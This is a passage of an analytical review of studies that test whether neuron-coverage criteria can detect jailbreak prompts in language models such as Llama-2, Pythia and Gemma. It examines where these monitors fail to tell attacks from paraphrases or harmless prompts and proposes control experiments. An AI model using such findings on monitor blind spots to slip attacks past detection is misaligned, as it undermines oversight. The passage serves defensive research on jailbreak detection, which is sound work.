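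Zhou and colleagues found that coverage rose significantly on all five criteria when they added jailbreak prompts to the base suite. They conclude that all five can detect attack queries, and the result meets their sensitivity requirement as written. But if coverage on a criterion rises just as much when paraphrases are added, the increase is not evidence that the criterion can detect attacks.

TKNP is the clearest case of a measure that barely distinguishes jailbreak prompts from paraphrases, because almost every prompt adds a new pattern in the attention layers. On Llama, the 500 paraphrases produced 495 new patterns and the 500 jailbreak prompts produced 499. On Pythia, the paraphrases produced 491 and the jailbreak prompts 475.

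Counting patterns can separate jailbreak prompts from paraphrases where patterns repeat more often. In Llama's MLP layers, the base suite produced only 533 patterns. Jailbreak prompts added 483 more, while paraphrases added 113. But on Gemma, nearly every prompt had its own pattern in the MLP layers as well, and jailbreak prompts and paraphrases again added almost the same number.

The 500 plain harmful prompts probably included about 130 repeats. The full set raised TKNP, which closely tracks the number of distinct prompts, by 24.67% on both OPT and Llama, or exactly 370 new patterns in each model. Identical prompts always produce identical patterns, and two such different models are unlikely to have produced the same count by chance. Repeats could easily occur with JailBreakV, where several jailbreak prompts can share one underlying request, which then appears several times. If there were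 repeats, the other criteria understate how much coverage 500 different plain harmful prompts would add.

TFC has an impressive average, with a gain of 45.88% for jailbreak prompts against 24.09% for paraphrases. Most of that difference comes from OPT and Pythia:

| Model | Paraphrases | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.56% | 83.97% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.90% | 25.33% |
| Pythia-12B | 12.91% | 41.80% |
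| Gemma-2-27B-it | 31.00% | 32.43% |

On OPT, the gains correspond to only 43 and 131 new clusters. On Llama, paraphrases formed about 2,530 new clusters and jailbreak prompts about 2,575, a difference of fewer than two per layer.

A distance threshold that was too small probably explains the result for Gemma, but not for Llama. Llama's base suite formed 10,165 of a possible 48,000 clusters, which left plenty of room for a difference to appear. Replacing ordinary questions with jailbreak prompts lowered Llama's TFC by 6.97%, because the jailbreak prompts formed fewer new clusters. A different threshold might give a better result, but with the published one TFC does not detect attacks on this model.

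NC, TKNC and NLC were the only criteria that rose clearly more for jailbreak prompts than for paraphrases in the attention layers of all four models. This suggests that they respond to the type of prompt, but it doesn't show that they respond to model failures. Ren and colleagues found that altered texts that made a model give a wrong answer added only 0.32% more coverage than altered texts that did not.

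### Why Zhou and colleagues prefer NC and TKNC

Zhou and colleagues recommend NC and TKNC as the most effective criteria. They reject TKNP and TFC because paraphrases raise them too much. They judge that NLC passes this test, with an average gain of only 2.77%, so the objection to NLC concerns its stability.

Jailbreak prompts raised NLC by 108.73% on OPT, 31.72% on Gemma, 30.60% on Pythia and 5.07% on Llama. Zhou and colleagues calculated the variance of the gains across the models, which was 0.20 for NLC and 0.07 for TFC. The same calculation gives less than 0.01 for NC and TKNC. They conclude that NLC is too sensitive to changes in a model's size or architecture and performs poorly on Llama.

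A tester using NLC on a new model would not know what size of gain to expect. On Llama, 500 jailbreak prompts raised NLC by only 5%, but on Gemma, paraphrases alone raised it by 4.73%. A tester who set an alarm at 10% after working with the other three models would miss the jailbreak prompts on Llama, so the tester would first have to measure the gains from known paraphrases and known attacks on each model.

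However, variance is a somewhat unfair way to compare the criteria. It grows with the square of the gains, so a criterion that responds strongly to attacks tends to look unstable. Dividing the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by the average gain removes this effect and gives about 34% for TKNC, 50% for NC, 57% for TFC and 102% for NLC. NLC is still the least stable, but NC is now much closer to TFC than to TKNC. Stability alone also does little to make a criterion useful. TKNP is the most stable criterion because it counts prompts in every model, and its gains from jailbreak prompts ranged only from 32.23% to 33.27%.

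Another way to compare the criteria is to divide the gain from jailbreak prompts by the gain from paraphrases within each model.

| Model | NC | TKNC | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 4.1 | 3.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Pythia-12B | 5.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 3.7 | 2.3 | 6.7 |

By this measure, NLC separates the two types of prompt at least as well as TKNC in every model, including Llama, where Zhou and colleagues consider NLC poor. NC does better than NLC only on Llama. The preference for TKNC over NLC therefore depends on wanting gains of similar size across models. A tester who works with one model and can calibrate the criterion on it would find that preference hard to defend.

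TKNC is not fully consistent across models either. Paraphrases raised it by 10.74% on Pythia, more than the 8.55% that jailbreak prompts raised it on OPT, so no single TKNC cut-off can separate the two types of prompt on all four models. For NC, any cut-off between 4.78% and 7.94% would work, while for NLC the range is only 4.73% to 5.07%.

NLC has other weaknesses. It rose slightly in three of the four models when paraphrases replaced ordinary questions, although it should have fallen. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the first 1,000 questions had already saturated it, so another 500 questions or 500 paraphrases made little difference. On OPT, NLC rose by 110.20% when jailbreak prompts replaced 500 questions, but by only 108.73% when they were added to the full base suite. The second increase was smaller because NLC measures spread, and the jailbreak prompts made up a quarter of the larger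 suite, compared with a third of the smaller one.

For the same reason, the result can reverse with a different base suite. Wei and colleagues started with harmful prompts from SorryBench. Adding ordinary prompts raised NLC by 8.45% on average, while adding successful jailbreak prompts raised it by 1.19%.

NC has the strongest record of the five in these experiments. Jailbreak prompts raised it at least 3.7 times as much as paraphrases did in every model, and it behaved as expected in the replacement suites. However, Zhou and colleagues chose each model's activation threshold to give "the best performance", and NLC has no such setting. Some of NC's stability may therefore come from the tuning, and anyone applying it to a fifth model would have to find a suitable threshold before expecting similar gains.

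## Where in the model is the difference largest?

Jailbreak prompts raised NC far more in the attention layers than in the MLP layers, so anyone using coverage to tell them from ordinary prompts needs to know where to measure it. Zhou and colleagues compared attention layers with MLP layers, one block with another, and the last token of the prompt with the first tokens of the answer.

### Relative coverage growth

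They made these comparisons with a single number, relative coverage growth (RCG):

RCG = max((C_jailbreak − C_paraphrase) / C_base, 0)

C_base is the coverage from the 1,500 ordinary questions. The other two terms are the coverage after adding 500 jailbreak prompts to those questions and the coverage after adding 500 paraphrases instead. In the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, jailbreak prompts raised NC by 18.87% and paraphrases by 3.20%, so the RCG is 15.67%.

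RCG is never negative, so it doesn't show when paraphrases produce a larger gain than jailbreak prompts. In Pythia's MLP layers, for instance, paraphrases raised TFC by 23.92% and jailbreak prompts by 22.34%. RCG is zero here, as it would be if the two gains were equal.

The formula also leaves out plain harmful prompts and new ordinary questions. A high RCG could therefore mean that a layer responds to jailbreak prompts in particular, to harmful subjects, or to any new text.

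### Attention layers and MLP layers

The table gives the RCG for NC and TKNC, the two criteria that Zhou and colleagues preferred.

| Model | NC, attention | NC, MLP | TKNC, attention | TKNC, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 6.00% | 4.29% | 6.10% | 3.43% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.67% | 2.16% | 11.65% | 21.09% |
| Pythia-12B | 19.28% | 0.76% | 10.46% | 6.99% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 7.35% | 0.89% | 11.32% | 3.67% |

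Attention layers have the higher RCG in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is TKNC on Llama, where the MLP layers score almost twice as high. Llama is also an exception on TKNP and TFC, where its MLP layers separate jailbreak prompts from paraphrases better than its attention layers do, and on NLC, where the two are about equal. NC is the only one of the five criteria on which Llama's attention layers do clearly better.

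Even when NC rises in the MLP layers, the jailbreak may not be the cause. In Llama's MLP layers, plain harmful prompts raised NC by 2.85% and jailbreak prompts raised it by 2.84%. The two gains were also close on Pythia (1.03% and 1.10%). But in the attention layers of every model, jailbreak prompts raised NC at least 1.8 times as much as plain harmful prompts did.

The MLP result looks weaker still in the replacement suites, where jailbreak prompts take the place of 500 ordinary questions. In the MLP layers, NC fell by 1.94% on OPT and 1.59% on Pythia, and rose by 1.07% on Llama and 0.50% on Gemma. On average, jailbreak prompts covered slightly fewer MLP neurons than the ordinary questions they replaced. The small positive RCG values for NC in these layers are probably due to the paraphrases being near-copies. Among the MLP layers, TKNC rose only in Llama's, by 8.82%, which was more than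 the 5.62% rise in its attention layers.

### How much does the ceiling explain?

NC cannot exceed 1, and the MLP layers started closer to that limit. In Pythia, the base suite had already activated 93% of the MLP neurons, so no set of prompts could have raised NC there by more than about 7.5%, well below the 19.28% RCG in Pythia's attention layers.

We can partly correct for this by counting only the neurons that the base suite left uncovered. The last two columns of the next table, which we calculated from the published figures, show how much more coverage jailbreak prompts add than paraphrases do, as a share of those neurons.

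| Model | Base NC, attention | Base NC, MLP | Lead, attention | Lead, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.37 | 0.53 | 4% | 5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.51 | 0.77 | 16% | 7% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.53 | 0.93 | 22% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 0.30 | 0.52 | 3% | 1% |

After the correction, the attention lead on Pythia shrinks from 25 times the MLP lead to about twice, and on OPT the MLP layers move slightly ahead. Gemma is harder to explain this way, because nearly half of its MLP neurons were still uncovered and jailbreak prompts activated hardly any more of them than paraphrases did. The correction is imperfect, since the last few uncovered neurons in a layer may be unusually hard to activate.

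NLC has no maximum, so it provides another check on the ceiling's effect. In the attention layers, jailbreak prompts raised NLC by 106 percentage points more than paraphrases did on OPT, 29 more on Pythia and 27 more on Gemma. In the MLP layers of the same models, their lead was less than two points. So the ceiling accounts for a good part of the gap in NC, especially on Pythia, but attention layers still seem to separate jailbreak prompts from paraphrases better than MLP layers do in most of these models.

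Part of the remaining gap in NC may come from the choice of threshold. Zhou and colleagues used one threshold per model for both kinds of layer, which left the MLP layers with much higher base coverage. The threshold can make a large difference. When Ren and colleagues added texts altered by a character-swapping attack to a suite for Llama 2, NC rose by 0.2% at a threshold of 0.25 and by 12.4% at 0.75. They pooled attention and MLP outputs, so their result does not show which kind of layer would gain more from a higher threshold. A fairer comparison would set a separate threshold for each kind of layer so that both started from the same base coverage.

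### Why might attention layers respond more?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that attention layers capture relationships across the whole prompt, while MLP layers rely mainly on linear combinations of local features. Jailbreak prompts often place a request inside a long set of instructions, so attention layers would plausibly respond most.

But this explanation does not fit the way a block works. The MLP layer comes after the attention layer, so at the last token of the prompt its input includes information from the whole text. Its calculation is also not mainly linear, and Zhou and colleagues describe it earlier in the paper as a series of nonlinear operations that capture complex relationships.

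The explanation also does not account for why Llama's MLP layers do better on three criteria. None of the experiments tested the explanation directly. One test would be to compare jailbreak prompts with harmless prompts of the same length and layout. If the attention layers responded equally to both, they would be picking up the form of the prompt.

### Which blocks separate the prompts best?

Zhou and colleagues also calculated RCG for each block separately. For NC, every model had a continuous range of blocks with high values:

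| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks with high RCG for NC |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 1 to 8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 5 to 21 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 23 to 33 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 46 | 5 to 30 |

The researchers conclude that the intermediate blocks matter most for NC. This fits Llama and Gemma, but Pythia's range of high values lies almost entirely in the last third of the model. The results therefore don't show which blocks a tester should measure in a fifth model. The researchers also set no cut-off for a "high" value, so the limits of each range are imprecise.

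TKNC's RCG varied less across blocks and was generally slightly higher in the early blocks than in the later ones.

NC and TKNC may differ because NC applied the same threshold of 0.25 to every block. Zhou and colleagues recorded the highest activation of every neuron in Llama and found that both the average and the spread of these values increased with depth. Early neurons might therefore rarely reach the threshold, while many late neurons would pass it on almost any prompt, so NC could differ much only in the blocks in between. TKNC ranks neurons within each layer, so a general increase in activation does not affect it. If this explanation is right, setting the threshold separately for each block should flatten the profile for NC as well.

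The late blocks can still contain information about the type of prompt when their RCG is low. The clustering experiment separated the types most clearly in block 31, well outside the range where NC works best on Llama. The experiment used hidden states, which can still hold what earlier blocks added, while the coverage figures reflect only each layer's own output.

Wei and colleagues compared four neighboring layers of Vicuna-7B, using their own criteria. They added either successful jailbreak prompts or more plain harmful prompts to a base suite of plain harmful prompts. The average gains across their six criteria were:

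| Layer | Jailbreak prompts | More plain harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.23% | 7.23% |
| 16 | 6.87% | 6.83% |
| 17 | 13.83% | 7.82% |
| 18 | 9.55% | 8.73% |

On these figures, nearly all of the advantage for jailbreak prompts comes from layer 17, and layers 15 and 16 show almost none. The paper nevertheless concludes that the choice of layer within this range is not critical.

With dozens of blocks to choose from, some will look good by chance. A tester who picks the best blocks on one set of jailbreak prompts should check them on another set before relying on them.

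### Before and during the answer

All the results from Zhou and colleagues so far come from the last token of the prompt. Activations from later tokens, in the model's response, might show the failure more clearly, because a harmful response can begin with harmless words. If a model answers a request for a death threat with "Sure, here's a convincing death threat", the harmful meaning appears only with "death".

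Zhou and colleagues calculated RCG at ten consecutive positions, starting with the last token of the prompt and continuing into the answer. They always used the model's most probable next token, so that chance would not affect the answers. In Llama, Pythia and Gemma, RCG fell significantly as the model generated more tokens, for both criteria and in both the attention and the MLP layers. In OPT, the smallest model, it fluctuated in the attention layers without a clear rise and mostly fell in the MLP layers. Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring at the last prompt token, which also avoids having to generate an answer.

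They suggest that larger models produce more diverse outputs, which makes the suites look more alike. Alternatively, the activations may come to depend more on the words the model has just written, and answers to very different prompts can begin with the same few words. They also don't say whether coverage at each position includes the earlier positions. If it does, the base suite would cover more neurons with every token, leaving fewer for jailbreak prompts to add.

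In either case, the difference is already present before the model starts its answer, so it reflects how the model processes the prompt and cannot be a reaction to harmful text in the answer. A detector could therefore use it to act before any answer exists. The difference is less useful for finding failures, because the model may still refuse.

The activations at the last prompt token may still contain some information about what the model will do, because the model uses them to choose the first word of its answer. Testing this would require comparing jailbreak prompts that succeed with ones that fail, but the coverage experiment put both kinds in the same suite. The experiment also stopped after ten positions, which is often too early for an answer to contain much harmful detail. Coverage might separate harmful answers from refusals at later positions.

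### Newer models

There appears to be no published comparison by layer and prompt type for mixture-of-experts or reasoning models. Gemma-2-27B-it is the largest model in the studies discussed here, and Wei and colleagues describe larger frontier models as an open question for their criteria.

Mixture-of-experts models would complicate the comparison between attention and MLP layers. They typically replace the MLP layer in a block with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A neuron in an expert that receives no tokens has no activation, so MLP coverage would depend on where the model sends each token as well as how strongly neurons respond.

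Two related papers examine how mixture-of-experts models use their experts on ordinary material. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) reports how often models activate different shares of their experts on mathematics and programming tests. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selects neurons associated with particular subjects and finds that most of them are in a minority of experts. A harmless prompt on a new subject might therefore raise MLP coverage considerably, just by activating experts that the base suite rarely used.

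Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so the last prompt token could be thousands of tokens away from the answer. Whether the model refuses might be determined somewhere in between, and the ten-position experiment is too short to show whether coverage would be informative there.

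## Does a rise in coverage mean that a prompt is an attack?

A rise in coverage does not by itself mean that a prompt is an attack. It means the prompt produced activity that the base suite did not, and many harmless prompts do that too. Wei and colleagues found that when the base suite consists of harmful requests, ordinary prompts raise coverage more than successful jailbreak prompts do.

This fits the gains that Zhou and colleagues measured, because their base suite consisted of ordinary questions. But it doesn't show which feature of the jailbreak prompts caused those gains.

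### Three possible causes

The jailbreak prompts in that experiment asked for something harmful, and some of them presumably got answers that the model should have refused to give. They also used attack templates, were longer than the ordinary questions and covered different subjects. Coverage could rise because of the harmful intent, the failure to refuse, or simply because the prompts were unlike the base suite, and all three may contribute.

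Harmful intent seems to explain little of the gain in NC. Plain harmful prompts also have that intent, but in the attention layers their average gain was less than half that of jailbreak prompts.

A failure to refuse does not explain the rise in coverage much better. Pythia-12B and OPT-125M often fail to refuse even direct harmful requests, so if such failures raised coverage, plain harmful prompts and jailbreak prompts should have had similar effects on these two models. But jailbreak prompts raised NC about three times as much as plain harmful prompts did on Pythia, and about twice as much on OPT. Any repeats among the plain harmful prompts would hardly account for differences that large.

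These results fit the explanation that coverage rises when prompts differ from the base suite, since an attack template is unusual text for a model with or without safety training. Zhou and colleagues mention unusual templates when they discuss the less aligned models. However, their suites include no harmless requests in attack templates, so we can't separate the effect of a template from that of the harmful request inside it.

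A tester could easily build the missing suite by replacing the harmful request in each of the 500 jailbreak prompts with an ordinary one, such as a request for a bread recipe, and leaving the template unchanged. The table shows what each explanation predicts for this suite and three others.

| Prompts added to ordinary questions | If harmful intent raises coverage | If failure to refuse raises coverage | If unlikeness raises coverage |
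|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts that the model refuses | Large gain | Small gain | Moderate gain |
| Harmless requests in attack templates | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain |
| Jailbreak prompts that the model refuses | Large gain | Small gain | Large gain |
| Jailbreak prompts that the model answers | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain |

Length needs a separate control, such as harmless prompts that are as long as the jailbreak prompts but have no template. Although coverage here is measured only at the last token, that token's activations can draw on more text in a longer prompt.

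### When the base suite consists of attacks

In the four-neuron example, the jailbreak prompt C joined a suite of ordinary prompts and raised NC. Now suppose the base suite contains only C, which activates neurons 3 and 4. NC starts at 2/4, and adding the ordinary question A, which activates neuron 1, raises it to 3/4. The other criteria rise as well:

| Criterion | C alone | C and A |
|---|---|---|
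| NC (threshold 0.5) | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| TKNC (k = 1) | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| TKNP (k = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| TFC (distance 0.5) | 1 | 2 |
| NLC | 0 | 0.045 |

A second jailbreak prompt with nearly the same activations as C would not raise coverage under any of the first four criteria. A rule that treats any rise in coverage as a sign of attack would therefore flag the ordinary question and miss the second jailbreak prompt.

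Wei and colleagues ran this kind of test on real models. Their base suites contained plain harmful prompts from SorryBench or ORBench-Toxic, a set of thousands of harmful prompts in ten categories. They extended these suites with more plain harmful prompts, paraphrases written by the model Vicuna, ordinary prompts from the Alpaca dataset, or successful jailbreak prompts. They ran the suites on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2.5-7B and computed the same five criteria as Zhou and colleagues.

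The suite sizes are not stated beside the results, but TKNP gives an indication of them. On Qwen with SorryBench, TKNP was 200 for the base suite, and each addition raised it by exactly 25% of that figure. If each prompt formed its own pattern, the base suite had 200 prompts and each addition had 50.

The table gives the average gain over the three models and the five criteria.

| Prompts added to plain harmful prompts | SorryBench | ORBench |
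|---|---|---|
| More plain harmful prompts | 8.75% | 7.90% |
| Paraphrases | 7.77% | 21.65% |
| Ordinary prompts | 21.56% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | 9.60% | 12.89% |

Ordinary prompts raised coverage more than twice as much as jailbreak prompts on SorryBench and more than three times as much on ORBench. On ORBench, even the paraphrases raised it more than the jailbreak prompts did. Zhou and colleagues used Alpaca questions as the familiar material in their base suite, whereas here similar questions were the new material.

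The averages exaggerate the effect because some of the starting values were tiny. TKNC and TKNP account for about 77% of the 43.26% figure. On Llama with ORBench, the base suite produced only 3.5 top-neuron patterns on average across the layers, so a 98% gain means three or four more patterns. NC was saturated, so its gains mean little.

NLC gives cleaner evidence because it has no maximum and no threshold. Ordinary prompts raised it by 8.21% to 11.09% across all six combinations of model and benchmark, while jailbreak prompts raised it by 0.37% to 2.52%. So the finding that ordinary prompts raise coverage more does not depend on the tiny counts or on saturated NC.

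It is less clear how closely these jailbreak prompts resemble those in the earlier experiment. Wei and colleagues took them from the same pool as the base suite, and some may be direct requests that the model answered. If so, they had no unusual template to set them apart, and the small gain in coverage would be further evidence that much of the earlier gain came from the template.

These results do not rule out using coverage to detect attacks when the base suite consists of ordinary prompts, as it probably would for a company monitoring a chatbot. Even then, a harmless prompt in an odd format could cause the same kind of rise in coverage as an attack.

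### Measuring only some directions

Wei and colleagues proposed their own criteria, RACC, as a remedy. Instead of counting all the neurons in a layer, RACC measures activity along a small number of directions that it finds with harmful prompts. It works in four steps:

1. Run 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, through the model and record the hidden states in layers 15 to 18.
2. In each layer, subtract the average hidden state and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which these prompts differ most.
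3. Measure how far each test prompt lies along each direction.
4. Compute coverage from these measurements and average it over the four layers.

For a test prompt x with hidden state h(x), the activation of direction j is

f(j, x) = v(j) · (h(x) − μ)

where v(j) is the direction, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration set, and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A layer in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 outputs, so using 64 directions makes the calculation much smaller.

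RACC then computes six criteria. Three measure the directions separately:

- SFC is the share of directions with an activation above 5 on at least one prompt.
- TKFC is the share of directions that rank among the two strongest on at least one prompt.
- FIC divides the range of each direction into ten bins and gives the share of bins that the suite reaches.

The other three measure combinations:

- SCC is the share of 32 clusters, formed from the calibration prompts, that the suite reaches.
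- PCC is the share of pairs of directions that both exceed 2.5 on the same prompt.
- CBC is the share of clusters for which some test prompt is nearest to that cluster's center but still more than 8 away from it.

SFC, TKFC and FIC are closely related to NC, TKNC and KMNC. PCC is new here and counts pairs of directions. With 64 directions there are 2,016 possible pairs, and a prompt that activates 24 directions covers 276 of them, or about 14%.

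The table shows the average gain over the six criteria and the three models.

| Prompts added to plain harmful prompts | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| More plain harmful prompts | 5.82% | 11.02% |
| Paraphrases | 1.74% | 6.74% |
| Ordinary prompts | 0.76% | 2.68% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | 7.67% | 17.89% |

Under RACC, ordinary prompts add the least coverage and jailbreak prompts the most. When the size of the suite stayed fixed, replacing some harmful prompts with ordinary ones lowered RACC by 4.90% on SorryBench and 9.57% on ORBench, but raised the average of the five older criteria by 16.76% and 30.35%, respectively.

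### Why RACC ignores ordinary prompts

RACC may respond weakly to ordinary prompts largely because of how it chooses its directions. Its calibration set contains only harmful prompts, so the analysis finds how harmful prompts differ from one another but cannot find how they differ from harmless ones.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, one for the topic and one for how harmful the request is. Two equally harmful calibration prompts are at (−2, 3) and (2, 3). Their average is (0, 3), and they differ only along the topic direction. An ordinary prompt at (0, 0) has an activation of zero in that direction, so it adds little coverage even though it is far from both harmful prompts. A jailbreak prompt at (4, 1) has an activation of 4 and adds more, but a harmless prompt at (4, 0) would add just as much because its activation is also 4.

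Real hidden states are far more complicated, but an example in the paper supports the same conclusion. Among the ORBench prompts that Wei and colleagues examined on Vicuna, the one that raised PCC most was a harmless request for the model to explain how it protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions. RACC may therefore respond to topics that often come up in harmful requests, whether or not the user means harm.

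The ordinary prompts in the experiment came from a general collection of instructions, so they were an easy test. A harder test would use harmless questions about the same topics as the attacks, such as how to store household chemicals safely or recognize a fraudulent email. If these questions raised RACC as much as harmful requests did, a rise in RACC would show only that a prompt was about a sensitive subject.

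Another experiment shows how much RACC depends on the calibration topics. The researchers took calibration prompts from two harm categories and compared three test suites of 100 prompts, each covering two categories. Average RACC coverage was 10.13% lower when the test suite shared one category with the calibration set than when it shared both, and 25.10% lower when it shared neither. They regard this as evidence that RACC measures specific concepts rather than anomalies in general. RACC could therefore score harmful prompts too low if they are of a kind missing from the calibration set.

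### Can RACC recognize successful jailbreak prompts?

There is stronger evidence that RACC is insensitive to ordinary prompts than that it detects successful jailbreak prompts. On SorryBench, jailbreak prompts raised coverage by an average of only 1.85 percentage points more than the same number of additional plain harmful prompts. On Vicuna, the two gains were practically equal, at 7.63% and 7.62%.

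That comparison also seems to vary a good deal between runs. The paper reports three sets of results for Vicuna on SorryBench with the default settings, in which jailbreak prompts led by 0.01, 0.29 and 4.44 percentage points. This variation makes the lead hard to interpret, especially without error bars.

When the researchers varied the settings for SFC, TKFC and FIC on this model and benchmark, jailbreak prompts never raised coverage more than the additional harmful prompts did. With the SFC threshold at 8, for example, jailbreak prompts raised coverage by 3.39% and additional harmful prompts raised it by 37.97%. The researchers nevertheless describe the advantage of jailbreak prompts as consistent and substantial at every setting. On Vicuna-13B, the largest model they tried, the average gains on ORBench were 5.14% and 5.04%.

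On the other two models, jailbreak prompts from ORBench raised RACC more than additional plain harmful prompts did. The rise was 20.50% compared with 12.77% on Llama, and 20.67% compared with 11.20% on Qwen. So jailbreak prompts may raise RACC more in some models, but the difference isn't dependable enough to treat a rise in RACC as a sign that the model has failed.

Two features of the design also favor RACC over the older criteria. The calibration prompts and the test prompts came from the same benchmark, although no prompt appeared in both. Calibrating on SorryBench and testing on ORBench would be more demanding. The older criteria ran with settings from another study, which left NC saturated.

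The people who designed RACC also ran the comparison and chose the three requirements it had to meet. They published their code, so others can repeat the comparison. Until somebody does, I would treat the result for ordinary prompts as promising and the result for jailbreak prompts as uncertain.

### Do errors add coverage of their own?

Ren and colleagues tested more directly whether coverage rises because a model fails. They used ordinary language tasks, such as classifying news stories or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They started with 5,000 test examples that a model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class.

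They then made two sets of 5,000 altered copies. One set contained noise, small changes to letters or words that left the model's answer the same. The other contained adversarial examples, where similar changes made the answer wrong. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" didn't change the model's answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

Adding either set to the original examples gives a suite of 10,000 texts. If coverage rises equally with both sets, the rise comes from the new text. If it rises more with the adversarial examples, the errors may have contributed to the extra coverage.

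On average, the adversarial examples raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the noise did. The difference is 0.32 in the abstract, 0.28 in the results section and 0.23 when calculated from the published table. All three figures are small compared with the rise from noise alone, which was about 4.6 points according to the table. The rise from noise was therefore roughly 95% as large as the rise from the adversarial examples.

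Harmless changes to a prompt can raise coverage almost as much as adversarial ones. SNAC is the share of neurons that exceed their highest activation on the training data. In decoder-only models, adversarial examples raised SNAC by 0.226. Noise, which consisted of minor edits that didn't change any answers, raised it by 0.218, or more than a fifth of all neurons.

The decoder-only models tested here, Llama 2 and GPT-2, matter most for our purposes because they generate text one token at a time, as chatbots do. They also produced the clearest exceptions to the overall result.

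| Criterion, decoder-only models | Rise from noise | Rise from adversarial examples | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| NBC | 0.216 | 0.221 | 0.020 |
| SNAC | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.019 |
| Causal criterion | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

In one of the three types of model, adversarial examples raised NC at a threshold of 0.75 more than twice as much as noise did. The p-value was 0.002, which means that a difference at least this large would have a 0.2% probability if errors had no real effect. The other two types showed almost no such difference. In encoder-only models, such as BERT, adversarial examples raised coverage by 0.026 and noise raised it by 0.024.

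These differences are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Across all models and criteria, 16 of the 26 reported p-values were below 0.05, when we would expect one or two if errors had no effect. But each p-value comes from five random subsamples of the same data, so a low p-value shows only that the difference is stable within these datasets. A new task or kind of attack could give a different result.

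Even the larger difference may not come entirely from errors. An attack keeps changing a text until the model gives a wrong answer, so it may change more words than the noise does. The two sets match in the number of texts and the type of change, but a stricter test would also match the number of changes in each text.

A misclassified news story is also quite different from a jailbreak. The adversarial examples differ from the originals by a few letters or words, while a jailbreak prompt may add several paragraphs. The model also fails by choosing the wrong label, not by giving a harmful answer when it should have refused. The result therefore makes it doubtful that failures generally change coverage much, but it doesn't show how much successful jailbreaks change it.

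The equivalent experiment for jailbreaks would use pairs of prompts with the same template and similar requests, where the model answers one and refuses the other. Adding the answered prompts to one copy of a base suite, and the same number of refused prompts to another, would show whether coverage rises more when the model fails to refuse. This would be a fairer test than comparing jailbreak prompts with paraphrases, because the two sets of prompts would look alike.

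### Coverage and variety

Coverage does follow the variety of a test suite fairly well. Ren and colleagues tested this in two ways, again with models trained for particular tasks.

One experiment compared three suites of examples. The first contained 5,000 different examples. The second was the same size but was made from a small number of examples and many slightly altered copies of them. The third used the same small starting set with even more altered copies, so it was larger than the first but much less varied. The researchers expected coverage to be highest for the first suite, lower for the third, and lowest for the second.

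This order held in 26 of 33 combinations of model, criterion and setting on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on text generation. On Llama 2, for example, NBC was 0.450 for the original examples, 0.362 for the large suite of copies and 0.263 for the small one. The number of tests alone cannot explain the order, because the suite with the most tests did not have the highest coverage.

Most of the exceptions came from NLC, which similar copies can lower, and from NC at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, NC was already 1.000 for all three suites on BERT, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

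The other experiment varied the number of classes, comparing 2,500 examples from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two. The expected order held in 30 of 33 combinations. The table shows some of the values for Llama 2.

| Criterion | 2,500 from one class | 5,000 from one class | 5,000 from two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 0.339 | 0.347 | 0.371 |
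| KMNC, 100 sections | 0.801 | 0.823 | 0.875 |
| NBC | 0.313 | 0.327 | 0.450 |
| NLC | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.180 |

Doubling the number of examples from one class raised NBC by 0.014. When the added examples came from another class instead, NBC rose by a further 0.123. Most of Xie and colleagues' LeCov criteria also rose with the number of question categories.

The five older criteria did less well at reflecting the number of harm categories in a test suite. Wei and colleagues built suites of 100 harmful prompts from two, five or ten ORBench categories. Compared with two categories, average coverage on the older criteria was 3.93% lower with five and 1.12% higher with ten. RACC coverage was 21.01% higher with five and 52.23% higher with ten.

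Saturation explains why NC barely moved, but not why NLC fell by 3.64% with five categories and rose by only 2.12% with ten. The tasks may explain some of the difference from Ren and colleagues' results. Their models were trained to separate the classes that the experiment varied, so examples from different classes would tend to produce different activations. A general chat model wasn't trained to separate ORBench's ten categories and may respond to them more similarly. RACC had an advantage because its directions came from calibration prompts that covered the benchmark's categories.

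A rise in coverage is a reasonable sign that new prompts add variety to a test suite, provided that the coverage criterion isn't saturated and the comparison uses equal numbers of prompts. That variety may come from an attack, a new subject or a misspelled word, so the tester still has to read the prompts and check the model's answers. To be worth using, coverage would also have to measure variety better than methods that use only the text, since those don't need access to the model's activations.

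## Can coverage detect a jailbreak prompt?

Zhou and colleagues built a detector that classified about 94% of prompts correctly. It counts the neurons that a single prompt activates and passes the counts to a trained classifier, so it doesn't measure coverage. On a service where attacks are rare, its false alarms would greatly outnumber the attacks it caught. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare it with a linear classifier on the model's hidden states, which is an obvious alternative.

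### How the detector works

The detector uses the attention layers and the last token of the prompt, where NC had separated jailbreak prompts from paraphrases best. It works in three steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record the attention layer's outputs in every block.
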